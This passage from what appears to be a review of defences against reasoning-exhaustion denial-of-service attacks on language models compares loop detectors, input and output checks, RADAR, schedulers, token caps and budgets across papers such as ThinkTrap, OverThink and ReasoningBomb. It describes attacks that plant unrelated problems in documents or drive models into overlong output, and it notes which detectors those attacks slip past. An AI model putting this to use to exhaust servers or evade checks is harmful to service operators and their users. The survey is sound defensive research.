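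On Qwen3-32B, an input check flagged 0.2 percent of the attacks, an output check flagged 1.3 percent, and the two together flagged 1.6 percent. The combined check also flagged 1.1 percent of the AIME competition problems, so it hardly distinguished the attacks from difficult maths problems. The input check caught every AutoDoS prompt, while the output check caught only 13 percent of them.

The attack was partly adapted to such checks. Its designers kept the prompts natural, but the training rewarded long answers and variety, not success against a particular detector. The checks caught almost nothing, so a fully adaptive attack could hardly have done much better.

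### ThinkTrap: one detector and one scheduler

*ThinkTrap* describes a test of two defences on a server running a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The attacker sent ten prompts a minute, which a typical rate limit would allow.

The first defence looked for groups of four tokens that recurred too often within a sliding window. It reduced the attack's effect only slightly, and the server still collapsed after dozens of attack prompts. According to the paper, the outputs repeated ideas in moderately different words, which this kind of detector can't recognise. The detector also slowed the server from the start because it had to check every answer.

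The researchers prepared the attack prompts in advance, so the detector failed even though the attack had not been adapted to it. The paper doesn't report a threshold, recall or false positive rate, so it is unclear whether a better setting would have helped. ThinkTrap's outputs do sometimes contain loops. According to the paper, the model tends to repeat words or tokens at low temperatures. A detector might do better on those outputs.

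The second defence gave each request 1,024 tokens per turn and then moved it behind the other waiting requests. This kept the service running when a single user attacked. It worked less well when several attackers sent long requests at once, because ordinary users had to wait behind all of them.

The paper describes this scheduler in two ways. In one passage, a request that has used its 1,024 tokens waits for another turn, so it can eventually produce its full output. In another, the server terminates the request. The first version shares the server more fairly but saves no computation, while the second is a token cap.

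### Other ways to recognise needless reasoning

*OverThink* describes attacks that hide an unrelated problem in a document so that the model solves it alongside the user's question. The paper suggests two possible defences but reports no results for either. The first is to have a small model read the reasoning and notice the unrelated work. This doesn't depend on the reasoning repeating itself, but the paper warns that models may write more cryptic reasoning under pressure. The second is to decide in advance how much reasoning a request deserves, based only on the user's question so that the planted document can't influence the decision. Neither would help when the attacker writes the question.

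Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, try to recognise needless reasoning from the model's attention. Their system, RADAR, sorts output into four states: a direct answer, useful reflection, excessive reflection and a persistent loop. It uses three measurements:

- how the share of attention on the prompt changes over time
- how similarly the model attends to the same words in the prompt and in its own output
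- the logarithm of the output length

RADAR's micro-F1 score averaged 89.8 percent across five models. Micro-F1 equals ordinary accuracy when each output has exactly one label. The result is encouraging, but RADAR could still do poorly on the hardest distinction, between useful and excessive reflection, because the score averages over four states. RADAR also uses length as one of its measurements, so it may be more likely to judge a long solution to a hard problem excessive.

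When RADAR detects one of the two harmful states, it shifts the model's attention back towards a normal pattern. This lowered the share of looping outputs by an average of 9.8 percentage points, much less than the accuracy of the diagnosis might suggest. RADAR checks only when the total length reaches a power of two, so the checks become rarer as the text grows. If reasoning becomes excessive just after the check at 8,192 tokens, RADAR can't respond until 16,384.

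### Caps, budgets and hard questions

A token cap limits output length even when no defence detects the attack. LingoLoop reached every cap tested on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, producing 3.8 times the normal output with a cap of 256 tokens and 30 times with a cap of 2,048.

How much protection a cap gives depends on the server. In another ThinkTrap experiment, on a small server with four older graphics cards, a cap of 1,024 tokens made almost no difference and a cap of 256 still left the service much slower. Only a cap of 128 kept it stable. At ten attacks a minute, these caps limit the attacker to 171, 43 and 21 tokens per second. The server apparently couldn't spare 43 tokens per second, so the results reflect its low capacity more than the effectiveness of caps.

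*Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* reports that optimisations in modern serving systems make long-output attacks largely ineffective. If so, the servers that collapsed in ThinkTrap's tests may not represent large commercial services, though the operators of those services would still pay for the extra tokens.

*ReasoningBomb* reports a simulation with a cap of about 32,000 tokens, in which attacks made up 10 percent of requests but used 64 percent of the computing time. Ordinary throughput fell by about half. On average, then, each attack took about 16 times as long as an ordinary request. If a lower cap reduced this to four times, the attacks' share of computing time would fall to 31 percent.

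The objection is that a lower cap also cuts off people with hard questions. How serious this is depends on the model, as these average output lengths from *ReasoningBomb* show:

| Model | AIME problems | Strongest ReasoningBomb set |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 18,136 | 21,538 |
| Qwen3-32B | 12,662 | 24,024 |
| GPT-5 | 2,222 | 9,746 |

For GPT-5, a cap of 5,000 tokens would probably leave most of the competition answers intact and roughly halve the attack's output. For DeepSeek-R1, no cap separates legitimate answers from the attack's output. A cap of 18,000 tokens would cut off many legitimate answers and still let an attacker use nearly that many tokens on every request.

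Scheduling is gentler because it delays long answers without cutting them off. With 1,024 tokens per turn, an average AIME answer on Qwen3-32B needs 13 turns, and on a busy server the user waits before each turn. *ThinkTrap* acknowledges this slowdown for mathematics and planning a robot's actions.

A token budget for each user over a longer period avoids judging any single question. Suppose each user of Qwen3-32B may generate 500,000 tokens a day. That covers about 39 average AIME problems, but an attacker sending ten ReasoningBomb prompts a minute would use it up in just over two minutes. The budget fails if the attacker can open many accounts, but it interferes much less with hard questions than a tight cap does.

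### Which defences cover which attacks

In the table below, "effective" means that a defence clearly reduced an attack or its consequences in at least one test. Almost all of those tests used attacks not adapted to the defence. The first three columns describe the input and the last describes the output, so one attack can belong in two columns.

| Defence | Unlikely-token prompts | Fluent prompts | Perturbed audio or images | Loop-free overlong output |
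|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop detectors and other output checks | Tested and effective: RecurrentDetector, on most models | Tested and weak: *ReasoningBomb* | Tested and weak: *LingoLoop Attack*, images only | Tested and weak: *ThinkTrap* |
| Changes to the decoder | Tested and effective: PD3F | Tested and effective: PD3F, though service stayed slow | Tested and weak: *LingoLoop Attack*, images only | Untested on needless reasoning |
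| Perplexity filters and other input checks | Tested and effective: Al-Lawati and colleagues | Tested and weak: *ReasoningBomb* | Tested and weak: guardrail models in *LingoLoop Attack* | Tested and weak: *ReasoningBomb* |
| SHIELD | Tested and effective: with stored examples | Tested and effective: AutoDoS, with stored examples | Untested | Untested on needless reasoning |
| Audio and image filters | Untested: nothing to filter | Untested: nothing to filter | Tested and effective: MP3 compression of speech; untested on images | Untested |
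| Training against endless output | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Token caps and scheduling | Tested and effective: Li and colleagues, as a limit on length | Tested and effective: Feiglin and colleagues, as a limit on length | Tested and effective: *LingoLoop Attack*, as a limit on length | Tested and effective: scheduling in *ThinkTrap*, against one attacker |
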